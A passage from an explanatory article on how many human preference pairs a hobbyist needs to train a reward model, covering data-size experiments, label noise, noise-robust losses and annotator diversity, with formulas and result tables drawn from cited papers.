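| 2,890 | 74.2 | 71.2 | 41.6 | 46.2 |
| 5,780 | 74.2 | 70.9 | 51.1 | 52.6 |

An accuracy of 71% from 580 pairs is far above chance, so the 2,000-pair threshold does not hold for this network. Training also took at most 27 weight changes, because it made three passes through the 580 pairs in batches of at least 64. The newer network probably needs fewer pairs because it starts with better features. Its developer had trained it on much more text and already tuned it to follow instructions and give answers that people like, so it only had to learn from the 580 pairs which of its existing features to use. Size alone is unlikely to be the reason, because the 3-billion-parameter network of 2022 did no better below the threshold than far smaller ones.

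In a toy experiment in the same paper, a few dozen pairs were enough to raise accuracy well above chance. Each item was a list of 20 random numbers, a hidden formula gave it a value, and a very small network had to learn from pairs which items had the higher value. When the labels contained no errors, average accuracy was 70.8% with 25 pairs and 77.7% with 50. Real text is far more complicated, but a pretrained network may reduce a preference to a problem not much larger than this one.

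More data improves the score on RewardBench 2 much more than accuracy on held-out pairs. A tenfold increase in pairs raises held-out accuracy by 2.4 points with two training passes and not at all with three, while each doubling raises the RewardBench 2 score by about 6 points with either setting. At 580 pairs, the RewardBench 2 score is close to the 25% that guessing gives in most of its categories. With that many pairs, the model can predict what MultiPref's annotators will choose in seven cases out of ten, but it is poor at detecting false statements or answers to the wrong question.

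Accuracy may level off because a few easy cues, such as length or a tidy layout, predict most of the annotators' choices and the network learns these cues first. RewardBench 2 contains many items where such cues do not help, but Kaufmann and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. The labels may also leave little room for improvement, since annotators in comparable projects agree only about three-quarters of the time. A flat curve on held-out pairs is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is large enough. If a hobbyist stops at 600 pairs because accuracy has levelled off, more pairs might still have improved the model a great deal on harder comparisons.

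This seems to contradict Shen and colleagues, who found that accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising while benchmark scores often stayed flat. The range of dataset sizes may explain the difference, since Shen and colleagues describe 10,000 pairs as already sufficient on many tasks, and Kaufmann's curve ends well before that. MultiPref also covers general requests with careful annotation, whereas a model learns little about mathematics or chat from most SafeRLHF pairs, however many there are. The benchmark version does not explain the difference, because Kaufmann's models also improved on the original RewardBench, from 65.2 to 78.4.

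Whether an extra training pass helps is less clear-cut than it was in 2022, and it depends on what the owner wants the score to measure. At 580 pairs, a third pass raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.3 points and lowered held-out accuracy by 0.8. Doubling the data while keeping two passes raised the benchmark score by 3.0 points. At full size, a third pass lowered held-out accuracy by 3.3 points and raised the benchmark score by only 1.5. Most of the benchmark gain came in the Focus category, where the wrong answers respond to a slightly different prompt. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that longer training teaches the network to spot off-topic answers but also makes it overfit to other patterns in the training pairs.

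Most hobbyists will do only one run, which can also score well above or below the 30-run average. At 580 pairs, the standard deviation across runs was 2.2 points for held-out accuracy and 4.8 points for RewardBench 2. Two people with equally good datasets of this size could easily score 28 and 38 on RewardBench 2. With the full dataset, the standard deviation on RewardBench 2 fell to 2.7 points.

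These results apply to hobbyist datasets better than most do, because the smaller training sets came from few annotators. The team built each set by adding one annotator's pairs after another until it reached the target size, instead of drawing pairs at random. The 580-pair subsets therefore come from perhaps two dozen of the 227 annotators. That is still more people than a one-person hobbyist dataset has, and they all followed the same professional instructions. The team also tuned its training settings by hand using RewardBench 2 as a guide, so a first attempt with a low-code tool will probably score lower.

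### Getting more from each pair

A preference label usually shows only which response someone preferred. ResponseRank also uses the strength of the preference, which it can estimate from how far several annotators agree. Suppose four people compare two answers about candle wax. Three clearly prefer the one with workable steps, and the fourth slightly prefers the other. If a clear preference counts as 1, a slight one as 0.5 and a tie as 0, the agreement is (3 − 0.5) / 4, or 0.625. On a second pair, two people slightly prefer one response, one slightly prefers the other, and one calls it a tie, so the agreement is (1 − 0.5) / 4, or 0.125.

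The method then trains the network to give the first pair a larger margin than the second, and to give both a margin above zero. It places the pairs in a ranking by strength and adds a dummy entry with a fixed value of 0 in last place. With margins m₁ and m₂, the probability of the correct ranking is

P = e^m₁ / (e^m₁ + e^m₂ + 1) × e^m₂ / (e^m₂ + 1)

If the margins are 1.5 for the strong preference and 0.5 for the weak one, P is 0.39 and the loss is 0.94. Swapping the margins lowers P to 0.19 and raises the loss to 1.67. Bradley–Terry training gives the same total loss in both cases because it computes the loss for each pair separately. With only one pair in the ranking, the formula reduces to e^m / (e^m + 1), which is the Bradley–Terry model. In the MultiPref experiment, the rankings contained 4.6 pairs on average.

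When trained on all the pairs, the new method scored 55.6 on RewardBench 2, against 52.6 for ordinary training. With 70% of the pairs it scored 53.1, so it matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. But each pair needs four judgements instead of one, so the smaller set still takes 2.8 times as many judgements in total. Someone who already has several judgements per pair, like the Prolific project with its five, can use the method without collecting more. For someone who has time for 4,000 judgements, these results don't show that collecting four on each of 1,000 pairs is better than collecting one on each of 4,000.

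The new method also did not beat ordinary training on RewardBench 2 at the smallest sizes. At 580 pairs it scored 30.0 and ordinary training scored 33.2, and at 1,160 pairs both scored 37.7. On held-out pairs, the new method was already ahead at the smallest size, by 2.2 points over three passes of ordinary training and by 1.4 points over two.

With only one annotator, you can't judge the strength of a preference by agreement between people, but you can use other signals. Kaufmann and colleagues first tried the annotators' own statements of whether a preference was slight or clear, which raised the score by 0.6 points, a difference that could be chance. They also tried response time, on the theory that people decide faster when the preference is strong, and the score fell to 47.2. However, the response times in MultiPref included the time annotators spent answering further questions and writing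 justifications. A simple form with two buttons might record a more useful time, though nobody has shown this for text.

### Adding other people's pairs

The largest test of adding public data gives little reason to think that a hobbyist with 500 pairs would benefit from adding 50,000 public ones. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues started with a seed set of about 80,000 pairs and added public data in stages. During the first stage, which collected about a million pairs over eight rounds, they compared several ways of handling the same added pairs.

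| Treatment of the added pairs | Average benchmark score, seed set | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by language models alone | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, wrong labels swapped | 73.0 | 83.0 |

In the second stage, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the model trained on the seed set. With filtering, the score kept rising, and about 290,000 pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The human part of the filtering was slow. Fewer than 20 trained annotators, using search engines and other tools, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week in total, whereas Branwen could make 2,000 quick choices in ten hours.

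The seed set was 80 times the size of a typical hobbyist's, so these results do not rule out that raw public data could help someone who starts with 500 pairs. Kaufmann's curve suggests that general skills, such as noticing an off-topic answer, still improve quickly at that size. But the added pairs would outnumber the personal ones by 100 to one, so a model trained on the mixture would mostly learn other people's preferences.

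The choice of public dataset also affects accuracy. Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of about 40 public datasets, and the models' average scores over seven benchmarks varied.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mixture made for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 | 69.4 |
| All the datasets combined | 68.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 68.8 |
| HelpSteer2 | 63.6 |
| Chatbot Arena votes, 55k release | 62.5 |
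| Chatbot Arena votes, 100k release | 61.7 |
| Math-Step-DPO-10K, on mathematics | 60.2 |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness and attack prompts | 44.8 |

Combining everything was no better than using the best single mixture. Training on the larger release of Chatbot Arena votes gave a slightly lower average score than training on the smaller one, but it gave the highest score of all, 69.4, on the PPE human-preference test, which also consists of Chatbot Arena votes. The model in the last row scored only 41.9 on that test, where guessing gives 50, because it had learned preferences from its pairs that were contrary to what most Chatbot Arena visitors want from a chatbot.

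The table doesn't rank the datasets fairly by quality, because they also differ in size. The training settings also suit large datasets. In their development runs, Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on the data once, in batches of 256, with a learning rate (which sets how far each update moves the weights) of one millionth. If they used the same settings here, a dataset of 10,000 pairs gave the network only 39 small updates, and its score may be low partly because the model had barely changed. A dataset of 1,000 pairs would have given it four. Kaufmann and colleagues used a learning rate 15 times as high, with three passes and smaller batches. A low-code tool that copies its default settings from a famous large model could therefore make a good small dataset look useless.

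*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) controls for dataset size. It takes 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets (HH-RLHF, SafeRLHF, UltraFeedback and SHP, a set of votes on Reddit posts) and trains a separate linear head for each on top of a frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It tests all four models on the same UltraFeedback test pairs, relabelled by one of the Skywork reward models. The model trained on UltraFeedback is the most accurate, so accuracy still differs between datasets when the number of pairs is equal.

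According to the paper's theory, a reward model does well on new text when its training pairs produce large margins and are connected to the test, meaning that a chain of comparisons links the kinds of response in the training pairs to those in the test. SHP scored highest on connection, but UltraFeedback produced much larger margins and performed best. UltraFeedback also had an advantage because the test prompts and responses came from the same collection as its training pairs. Hobbyists therefore have good reason to collect pairs using the same model and prompts that they will later use the reward model to score.

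### Judges that write criteria first

Some newer systems reach high benchmark scores with only a few thousand training examples. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that uses two language models. The first reads the prompt and both responses and writes a short list of criteria, called a rubric. If the prompt asks for a summary, one criterion might be that the text must not stop in the middle of a sentence. The second model then uses the rubric to pick the better response. Both start from Qwen3-8B, a general model with 8 billion parameters.

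The team varied the amount of training data for each step. The system averaged 85.6 over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB when the rubric writer trained on 1,000 examples, and 86.0 when it trained on 12,000. The judge improved noticeably between 1,000 and 3,000 examples, with no clear gain after that up to 20,000.

These examples contain far more information than ordinary preference pairs, which record only which response won. Each example also includes a written rubric and, for the judge, a written justification, all produced by a teacher model with 235 billion parameters. The small models learn to imitate the teacher's reasoning. The judge was also competent before any training. The same Qwen model already averaged 76.4 without a rubric, so the whole procedure added only 9 or 10 points. The experiment has no results below 1,000 examples, and the curve may start to flatten below that.

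These results are less certain to hold for personal taste. The benchmarks reward general quality, which the teacher can already judge. The procedure also discards every rubric that does not lead the teacher to the dataset's label, so if a hobbyist prefers one poem to another for reasons the teacher cannot put into words, the filter will tend to remove that pair. A rubric-based judge is promising for someone whose preferences fit into a list of rules, such as a dislike of bullet points or a demand for metric units, but the results do not show that 1,000 examples are enough for other kinds of preferences.

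### Pairs and prompts

The number of pairs can overstate how much a dataset contains, because several pairs may share a prompt. MultiPref has about two pairs per prompt (10,461 pairs from 5,323 prompts), so even Kaufmann's 580-pair subsets probably covered several hundred different prompts. A hobbyist who ranks five responses to each prompt gets ten pairs from each ranking, and could reach 580 pairs with only 58 prompts.

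Those ten pairs partly repeat one another. If an annotator prefers A to B and B to C, the ranking already implies that A beats C. Five responses can be ranked in 120 different orders, while ten separate yes-or-no choices have 1,024 possible outcomes. One ranking therefore carries at most about as much information as seven separate choices, and 580 pairs made this way carry no more than about 400 would. All the choices within a ranking also concern the same request, so they may teach the network a good deal about candle wax and tablecloths but nothing about the annotator's taste in story endings.

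Ranking does reduce how much the annotator has to read. Ranking five responses gives up to seven choices' worth of information, whereas judging seven pairs on seven different prompts means reading 14 responses. None of the experiments above held the number of pairs fixed while varying the number of prompts, so it is still unclear which method produces the better reward model for the same hours of work. Their curves come from datasets with many prompts and likely overstate the accuracy someone would get from a thousand pairs collected on a few dozen prompts.

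## Wrong and inconsistent labels

Label noise means labels that differ from what the annotator would choose after careful thought. Every dataset contains some, and a small dataset has few correct pairs to outweigh the wrong ones. The damage depends on how many labels are wrong and on which pairs.

### Slips, close calls and systematic errors

A slip is a random labeling mistake. An annotator might click the wrong button, or stop reading carefully after two hours of comparisons. Slips can mislabel any pair, even when the difference between the responses is clear.

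A close call is a pair whose responses seem about equally good, so the same person might choose differently next week. Neither choice is a mistake, but the label carries little information. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) measured the effect of close calls using a small network and artificial data. The researchers turned between 10% and 80% of the pairs into close calls, in which each response had a 40% to 60% chance of winning. As the share of close calls rose, the network's choices fell further short of the best possible ones, and the results varied more between runs.

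Choosing responses that differ more from each other may not help much, because two responses, such as two poems, can have nothing in common and still be equally good. Shen and colleagues compared random pairs with an equal number of pairs whose responses had clearly different content. The dissimilar pairs often gave better accuracy with a 350-million-parameter network, but made little difference with networks of a billion parameters or more.

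Simulations need to model slips separately from close calls. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) uses an artificial annotator that compares sequences of actions instead of texts. The annotator is more likely to pick the better option when the difference is larger, so its errors at this step fall mainly on close pairs. It then reverses each label with a fixed probability, which affects clear pairs as often as close ones.

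A systematic error affects many labels in the same way because they share one cause. A script might swap the chosen and rejected columns, or treat 5 as the best rating when it was 1. If this happens to a whole file, the reward model learns to prefer the worse response. Accuracy on held-out pairs from that file will still look good, because their labels are reversed too.

Many labels in public datasets appear to be reversed. Liu and colleagues filtered out about 14 million of their public pairs, swapped the labels of these discarded pairs, and added those that now agreed with human judgement to the 26 million pairs they had kept. The average score of their 8-billion-parameter model over seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Part of the gain may come from having more data, and the experiment does not show whether careless annotators, faulty scripts or weak automatic judges produced the wrong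 labels.

Some systematic labelling habits affect training in the same way as random errors. Suppose an annotator who clicks the left button too readily mislabels 20% of pairs when the better response is on the right and none when it is on the left. If the better response appears equally often on each side, 10% of the labels are wrong. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this has the same effect on training as flipping 10% of labels at random, because a reward model's score for a response does not depend on its side. The proof assumes that the chance of error does not depend on the text, so it does not cover an annotator who favours long answers or the style of one language model. The paper nevertheless gives favouritism towards one model as an example.

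### Measured accuracy under random flips

The flip rate, e, is the share of pairs whose chosen and rejected labels are swapped. A model with true accuracy a agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a quarter of the test labels are flipped, a model that is right 80% of the time will appear 65% accurate, since 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65.

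| True accuracy | Measured, 10% flipped | Measured, 25% flipped | Measured, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 55% | 52% |
| 70% | 66% | 60% | 54% |
| 80% | 74% | 65% | 56% |
| 100% | 90% | 75% | 60% |

Flipped test labels also hide differences between models. At a 25% flip rate, a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 5, so a test needs about four times as many pairs to detect it.

A known flip rate e gives an estimate of the model's true accuracy, a = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e), but the division magnifies sampling error. On 200 held-out pairs, a measured accuracy of 65% has a standard error of 3.4 points. If the flip rate is 25%, the corrected accuracy is 80% with a standard error of 6.7 points, which makes the 95% interval about ±13 points. The formula also assumes that the model's mistakes are independent of the flips. A model that has learned the annotator's habitual errors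 will agree with the wrong labels and look better than it is.

A single annotator can estimate the flip rate, e, by labelling some pairs again without seeing the earlier answers. If each label independently has probability e of being wrong, the two rounds agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement on 82 of 100 pairs implies a flip rate of 10%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 15%. An annotator who remembers the first answers will underestimate the rate. Shen and colleagues cite two earlier projects in which agreement between different people was 73% and 76%. The same formula would give flip rates of 14% to 16%, but people also disagree because they have different preferences.

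### How many pairs a flip rate costs

Wrong labels in the training set make real preferences harder to detect. Suppose an annotator prefers answers with metric units in 60% of otherwise equal pairs. Among 100 labels, 60% is two standard errors above an even split, which is just enough to notice. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, the expected share falls to 55%, and reaching two standard errors takes 400 labels.

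Randomly flipping a fraction e of the labels multiplies the distance from an even split by 1 − 2e. The number of labels needed to detect a preference grows with the inverse square of that distance, so for near-even pairs each noisy label carries about (1 − 2e)² times as much information as a clean one.

| Flip rate | Information per label | Clean pairs that 1,000 noisy pairs are worth |
|---|---|---|
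| 5% | 0.81 | 810 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 640 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 360 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 250 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 160 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 40 |

Flipped labels reduce precision proportionally more when the preference is clear. If 25% of labels are flipped, measuring a 95% preference takes about 17 times as many labels as it would with no flips to reach the same precision, although finding out only which side of 50% it is on takes fewer.

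### Noise tests on large datasets

In experiments with large datasets, reward models appear to tolerate many wrong labels. When Shen and colleagues swapped a random 30% of the training labels in each of their four datasets, the models kept 79% to 95% of the accuracy they had reached with the original labels. Scores in the chat and safety categories of RewardBench hardly changed until the team had swapped 40% of the labels.

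These percentages make the models look better than they are, because a model that guesses would also keep much of the original accuracy. If the original accuracy was 70%, guessing would keep 71% of it. A model that keeps 79% scores about 55%, so it has lost about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. A model that keeps 95% has lost less than a fifth.

Even so, most of the models stayed well above chance. Shen and colleagues found that their predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 but usually didn't cross it, as expected when labels are flipped at random. If careful annotators would choose a response 95% of the time, they appear to choose it 68% of the time after 30% of the labels are flipped. The ideal reward margin between the two responses falls from 2.9 to 0.75, but the better response still scores higher. With unlimited data, random flips below 50% would not change the order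 of the responses, but they do lower the model's confidence, which affects its calibration.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports the same pattern on HH-RLHF. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, too little for a test on a few hundred pairs to detect. The accuracy of a reward model built on DeBERTa, a fairly small text model, stayed above 61% with up to 30% of labels swapped, but its average margin had already halved at 16%. The margin of a model built on the larger Gemma-2-2B halved at 33%. With half the labels swapped, accuracy fell to chance, but the scores followed response length. A reward model that has learned nothing about preferences can therefore still influence the length of a language model's responses when used to train it.

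Some noise tests replace labels at random instead of flipping them. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter network on 8,677 pairs from HelpSteer2, where annotators chose one of seven levels from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". They trained it to predict the level as well as the winner. To add noise, they replaced some labels with a level drawn at random from all seven. Three levels favour the wrong response, three favour the right one and one is a tie, so only about three-sevenths of the replaced labels changed direction.

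| Labels replaced | Labels reversed, approximately | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3 | 65.4 |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4 | 65.5 |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2 | 59.7 |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2 | 45.2 |

If a tie counts as half a reversal, replacing 50% of labels is about as harmful as flipping 25%. Shen and colleagues flipped 30%, which would correspond to replacing 60%.

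The 3.9-point drop in the second row may be partly due to chance. In another test, the team moved labels up or down by one level, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverses it. The RewardBench score was 80.8 with 75% of labels moved and 84.6 with all of them moved. Since more noise is unlikely to help, two runs can evidently differ by almost 4 points by chance. The fall to 75.7 is harder to attribute to chance. Most of it was in the reasoning category, where the score fell from 80.4 to 61.9, while the safety score fell by only 2 points.

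*PaTaRM* (2025) reports that an ordinary Bradley–Terry model did no better than chance when 50% of labels were flipped, while the paper's own system, which judges responses against written criteria, still performed well. At that flip rate the labels contain no information about which response is better, so the system's remaining skill most likely came from what the underlying language model already knew. The system's best score was also higher with 10% to 20% of labels flipped than with none. The paper suggests that mild noise breaks up superficial patterns, but the scores compared are the peaks of training runs, which depend partly on luck, so the result is a poor reason to tolerate mistakes in a small dataset.

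### From thousands of pairs to hundreds

There appear to be no published tests that swap labels in a preference dataset of a few hundred pairs. The smallest set in the experiments above has 8,677 pairs, from HelpSteer2. Recent work on repairing labels also uses large datasets. *PLC-DPO* (2026), for example, swaps 5% to 30% of labels at random, and two of its training sets contain 40,000 and 60,000 pairs.

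There is good reason to doubt that small datasets have the same tolerance, because large datasets can lose much of their information before accuracy suffers. Flipping 30% of the labels leaves about 16% of the information, and Shen and colleagues found that 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF was enough to reach 95% of full accuracy. Most models trained on HH-RLHF should therefore lose little accuracy when 30% of its labels are flipped. One 7-billion-parameter network kept only 79% of its accuracy, so this estimate is rough. HH-RLHF may already have been noisy, as Shen and colleagues suspect. If 20% of its labels were already wrong, flipping 30% of all labels at random would raise the share of wrong labels to 38%.

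A dataset of 500 pairs has no spare data to make up for wrong labels. If 30% of the labels are flipped, it provides about as much information as 80 clean pairs, far fewer than the smallest subset that Kaufmann and colleagues tested. A good pretrained network may still learn an easy preference, such as a dislike of bullet points, but it could miss a subtle one.

Wrong labels are also harder to correct for in a small dataset. In a set of 100,000 pairs, hundreds of other pairs about tone can offset one mislabelled comparison of two apologies. In a set of 500, that comparison may be the only one about tone, and with no correct labels to offset the error, the network may memorise it after several passes.

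### Flips that follow a pattern

Randomly flipped labels partly cancel out. Suppose the longer response is better in 500 of 1,000 pairs and the shorter one is better in the other 500. Flipping 20% of the labels in each group still leaves 500 labels favouring each length, so length doesn't predict the label. But if all 200 errors come from an impatient annotator rejecting good long responses, 700 labels favour the shorter response and 300 favour the longer one. The rule "prefer the shorter response" then matches 70% of the labels. Choosing the better response matches 80%, but is much harder to learn. On correct test labels, the length rule would be right only half the time.

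Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared the two kinds of noise on HH-RLHF. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with DPO and with Dr.DPO, a variant designed to withstand noisy labels. Both methods train with the Bradley–Terry formula and imply a score for each response, so pairwise accuracy means the same thing as it does for a reward model. In the patterned test, the team flipped labels based on response length, in a way that favoured shorter answers.

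| Labels flipped | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr.DPO, random | Dr.DPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 51.7 | 65.4 | 62.1 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 54.3 | 64.2 | 49.2 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 54.3 | 62.7 | 48.3 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 52.0 | 58.8 | 44.9 |

Flipping 20% of labels at random barely reduced DPO's performance, while flipping 20% by length removed two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. DPO did slightly better at 20% than at 10% in both tests, so differences of a point or two mean little. Dr.DPO, which is designed for noisy labels, did worse than DPO once 20% of labels were flipped by length, and fell below chance. This is probably because it gives less weight to pairs that fit the model badly. When most labels favour short answers, the pairs that fit badly are the correct ones in which a long answer won.

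Label errors concentrated in one topic can reverse what the model learns about that topic. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, show that the expected training loss on an example is a weighted average of the loss on the right label and the loss on the wrong one, with weights set by that example's chance of error. If that chance is 20% for every example, the right label always gets more weight. But if a hobbyist's set of 1,000 pairs includes 200 pairs of poems imported with the chosen and rejected columns swapped, the overall error rate is still 20%, while the rate for poems is 100%, and the model will learn to prefer the worse poem.

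### Noise rates in public datasets

Published estimates of label noise vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Pan and colleagues ran five public datasets through Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that differ from a trained classifier's predictions.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
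| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

Nobody re-annotated the flagged examples, and the highest figures can't be rates of random error. If 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF were random flips, even a perfect model would agree with only 61% of them, but the best method that Cho and colleagues tested reached 66.8%. One probable cause of the high figures is that the program evaluated responses one at a time, since Pan and colleagues list about twice as many samples for HH-RLHF as it has pairs. A good response that lost to a better one would then look mislabelled. A low figure does not prove that labels are correct either, because a classifier can learn a consistent error and then fail to flag it.

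Another approach is to swap suspicious labels and see whether training improves. *RLTHF* (2025) used a model's preferences to swap 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR, a set of choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Language models trained with DPO on the altered labels improved more than those trained on the originals. The swaps helped overall, but this does not mean that every swapped label was wrong.

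Replacing human labelers with a language model introduces different errors. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), a language model's labels matched those of Chatbot Arena visitors on 68% of 155,577 pairs, excluding ties. If both sources made independent errors at the same rate, each would be wrong 20% of the time. But the visitors had many different tastes, while a language model's labels tend to reflect the same preferences from one pair to the next. For someone with 500 personal pairs, adding automatic labels could make scattered mistakes systematic.

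### Losses that allow for noise

One way to correct for random flips is to change the training loss. Nishimori and colleagues describe robust DPO (rDPO), which adapts an older method for noisy labels. The same correction works for a reward model. If L(m) is the ordinary loss at margin m, the corrected loss is

[(1 − e) × L(m) − e × L(−m)] / (1 − 2e)

For the candle-wax pair, with a margin of 0.8, the ordinary loss is 0.37 if the label is correct and 1.17 if it is flipped. At a flip rate of 25%, the corrected loss is −0.03 for a correct label and 1.57 for a flipped one. Three-quarters of −0.03 plus a quarter of 1.57 is 0.37, the ordinary loss on a correct label, so the flips cancel out on average.

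The correction requires knowing the flip rate in advance. Rerating 100 pairs gives only a rough estimate, and someone who enters 25% when the true rate is 10% will train the model to be too confident. A single rate is also wrong for close calls and systematic errors. The correction also doesn't restore lost information. The corrected loss on a pair can fall without limit as the margin grows, so a large network that has memorised 500 pairs can keep lowering it by making the margins more extreme.

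Nishimori and colleagues propose symmetric losses, which do not require knowing the rate of flipped labels. A loss L is symmetric if L(m) and L(−m) add up to a constant, where m is the score of the labelled choice minus the score of the other response. Random flips then shrink the differences in expected loss between models without changing which model has the lowest. One example is 1 − P, where P is the probability that the model gives to the labelled choice. If the model scores the labelled choice far below the other response, the pair has almost no effect on the weights under this loss, whereas it has the largest effect under the ordinary one. This limits the harm from labelling mistakes, but it also makes the model slow to learn from correct labels that strongly contradict its scores. The team tested symmetric losses on handwritten digits and in language-model training, but their value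 for a few hundred preference pairs is unknown.

A third option is to leave out doubtful examples. Pan and colleagues trained small networks to predict ratings from an existing reward model's features, after deliberately corrupting the training labels. On HelpSteer, the mean squared error was 0.083 with ordinary training, 0.080 with a standard loss correction and 0.063 with their method, which ignores examples whose labels conflict with those of similar texts. The method worked best when the share of examples it ignored was close to the true noise rate, so it too depends on a good estimate of that rate. It also needs similar texts to compare, and a small dataset may have few.

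### Time spent on each label

Better labelling avoids the need to guess a flip rate. Liu and colleagues tested three ways of working with annotators, using the same annotators and three similar sets of pairs. They added each set to the training data of a reward model that averaged 71.0 on their benchmarks.

| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
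| Also a description of the task, the qualities to look for and guidelines for that pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also the full protocol, with search engines and other tools | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Under the full protocol, annotators had to look up factual claims and have code run before judging it. They could consult language models but had to make the decision themselves. The gain of 0.4 points could be chance, because models trained on the three sets had already differed by up to 0.6 points before the test. Most simple labelling forms offer the bare comparison. The larger gains may not carry over fully to personal taste, because the benchmarks reward factual and technical correctness, which tools can check. Written guidelines could still help a hobbyist apply the same standard in the tenth hour of labelling as in the first.

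Careful labelling takes longer. If it lowers the flip rate on near-even pairs from 20% to 5%, the information in each label rises from 0.36 to 0.81, so the extra care is worthwhile when each pair takes less than 2.25 times as long. Labelling every pair three times and taking the majority is less efficient than labelling new pairs. It lowers a 20% flip rate to about 10%, which gives 0.63 units of information for three judgements, while single judgements on three new pairs would give 1.08. Repeating a sample of perhaps 100 pairs is still useful for measuring the annotator's consistency.

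## When all the labels come from similar people

A consistent annotator can still have unusual taste. Suppose three friends who like brief answers choose the shorter response in 80% of their pairs, while the model's eventual users choose it only half the time. A reward model that always prefers the shorter response gets 80% on the friends' held-out pairs and 50% on the users' pairs. Testing on more of the friends' pairs cannot reveal the problem, because the same three people labelled the training and test sets. Agreement can be a useful training signal when annotators are varied, but friends may agree only because they have similar tastes.

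### Why more labels do not replace more people

Suppose a builder wants to estimate how often people in general prefer the shorter of two otherwise equal answers. The few people who label may differ from the average person, and each person's choices also vary from pair to pair. If the annotators are a random sample and each gives the same number of labels, the two errors add up like this:

variance of the estimate = between-person variance / number of people + label variance / number of labels

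The standard error is the square root of this variance. Suppose the standard deviation between people is 0.15. If the average person prefers the shorter answer half the time, about two-thirds of people prefer it between 35% and 65% of the time. The variance of a two-way choice is highest, at 0.25, when both options are equally likely. With three people and 600 labels, the variance is 0.15²/3 + 0.25/600 = 0.0079, and the standard error is 0.089.

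| People | Labels in total | Variance from people | Variance from labels | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 0.0225 | 0.0004 | 0.151 |
| 3 | 600 | 0.0075 | 0.0004 | 0.089 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 0.0075 | 0.00004 | 0.087 |
| 30 | 600 | 0.00075 | 0.0004 | 0.034 |

At Branwen's speed, the extra 5,400 labels from the same three people would take 27 hours and barely change the result. Dividing the original 600 labels among thirty people cuts the standard error by more than half and takes no extra labelling time.

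*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) proves an upper limit on the gap between a reward model's average loss on its training labels and its average loss across the whole population. Collecting more labels from each annotator lowers this limit only to a constant, which depends on how many annotators there are and how much they differ. The limit approaches zero only as the number of annotators grows. For a fixed number of labels, it is lowest when every label comes from a newly sampled person.

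A small dataset from many people can produce a model that predicts the preferences of people outside the dataset. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 paid participants compared chatbot responses written with and without details from their own chat histories. The researchers kept the 291 pairs with a strong preference, had a language model score the responses on about a dozen criteria, and fitted one weight per criterion. The resulting model correctly predicted 72.8% of choices by participants whose labels it had not trained on. The researchers did not test the same number of pairs from only a few people, so the experiment does not measure how much the variety of participants helped.

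Both the formula and the theorem assume that the annotators are a random sample of the people the model will serve, but friends and forum members are not a random sample. If members of a forum prefer short answers 10 percentage points more often than other people do, recruiting thirty of them instead of three gives a more precise estimate of the forum's preference, but that preference still differs from other people's by 10 points.

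### Who labels volunteer datasets

OpenAssistant, a project to build an open-source chatbot, collected messages and rankings from more than 13,500 volunteers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey that 270 contributors answered. Of these, 89.1% were male, and the median age was 26. Their education levels varied widely, and about 40% had never contributed to an open-source project before.

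The survey covered only about 2% of the volunteers, and the team recruited respondents through the project's Discord chat server, which favours active members. But a few very active people supplied a large share of the data, so the survey may describe the people behind a typical label better than the typical volunteer.

Uneven contributions make a dataset less varied than equal contributions from the same number of annotators would. One can correct for this by replacing the number of people in the formula with 1 divided by the sum of each person's squared share of the labels. If an organiser gives 400 of 600 labels and four friends give 50 each, the between-person error is the same as with about 2.1 equal contributors, rather than five.

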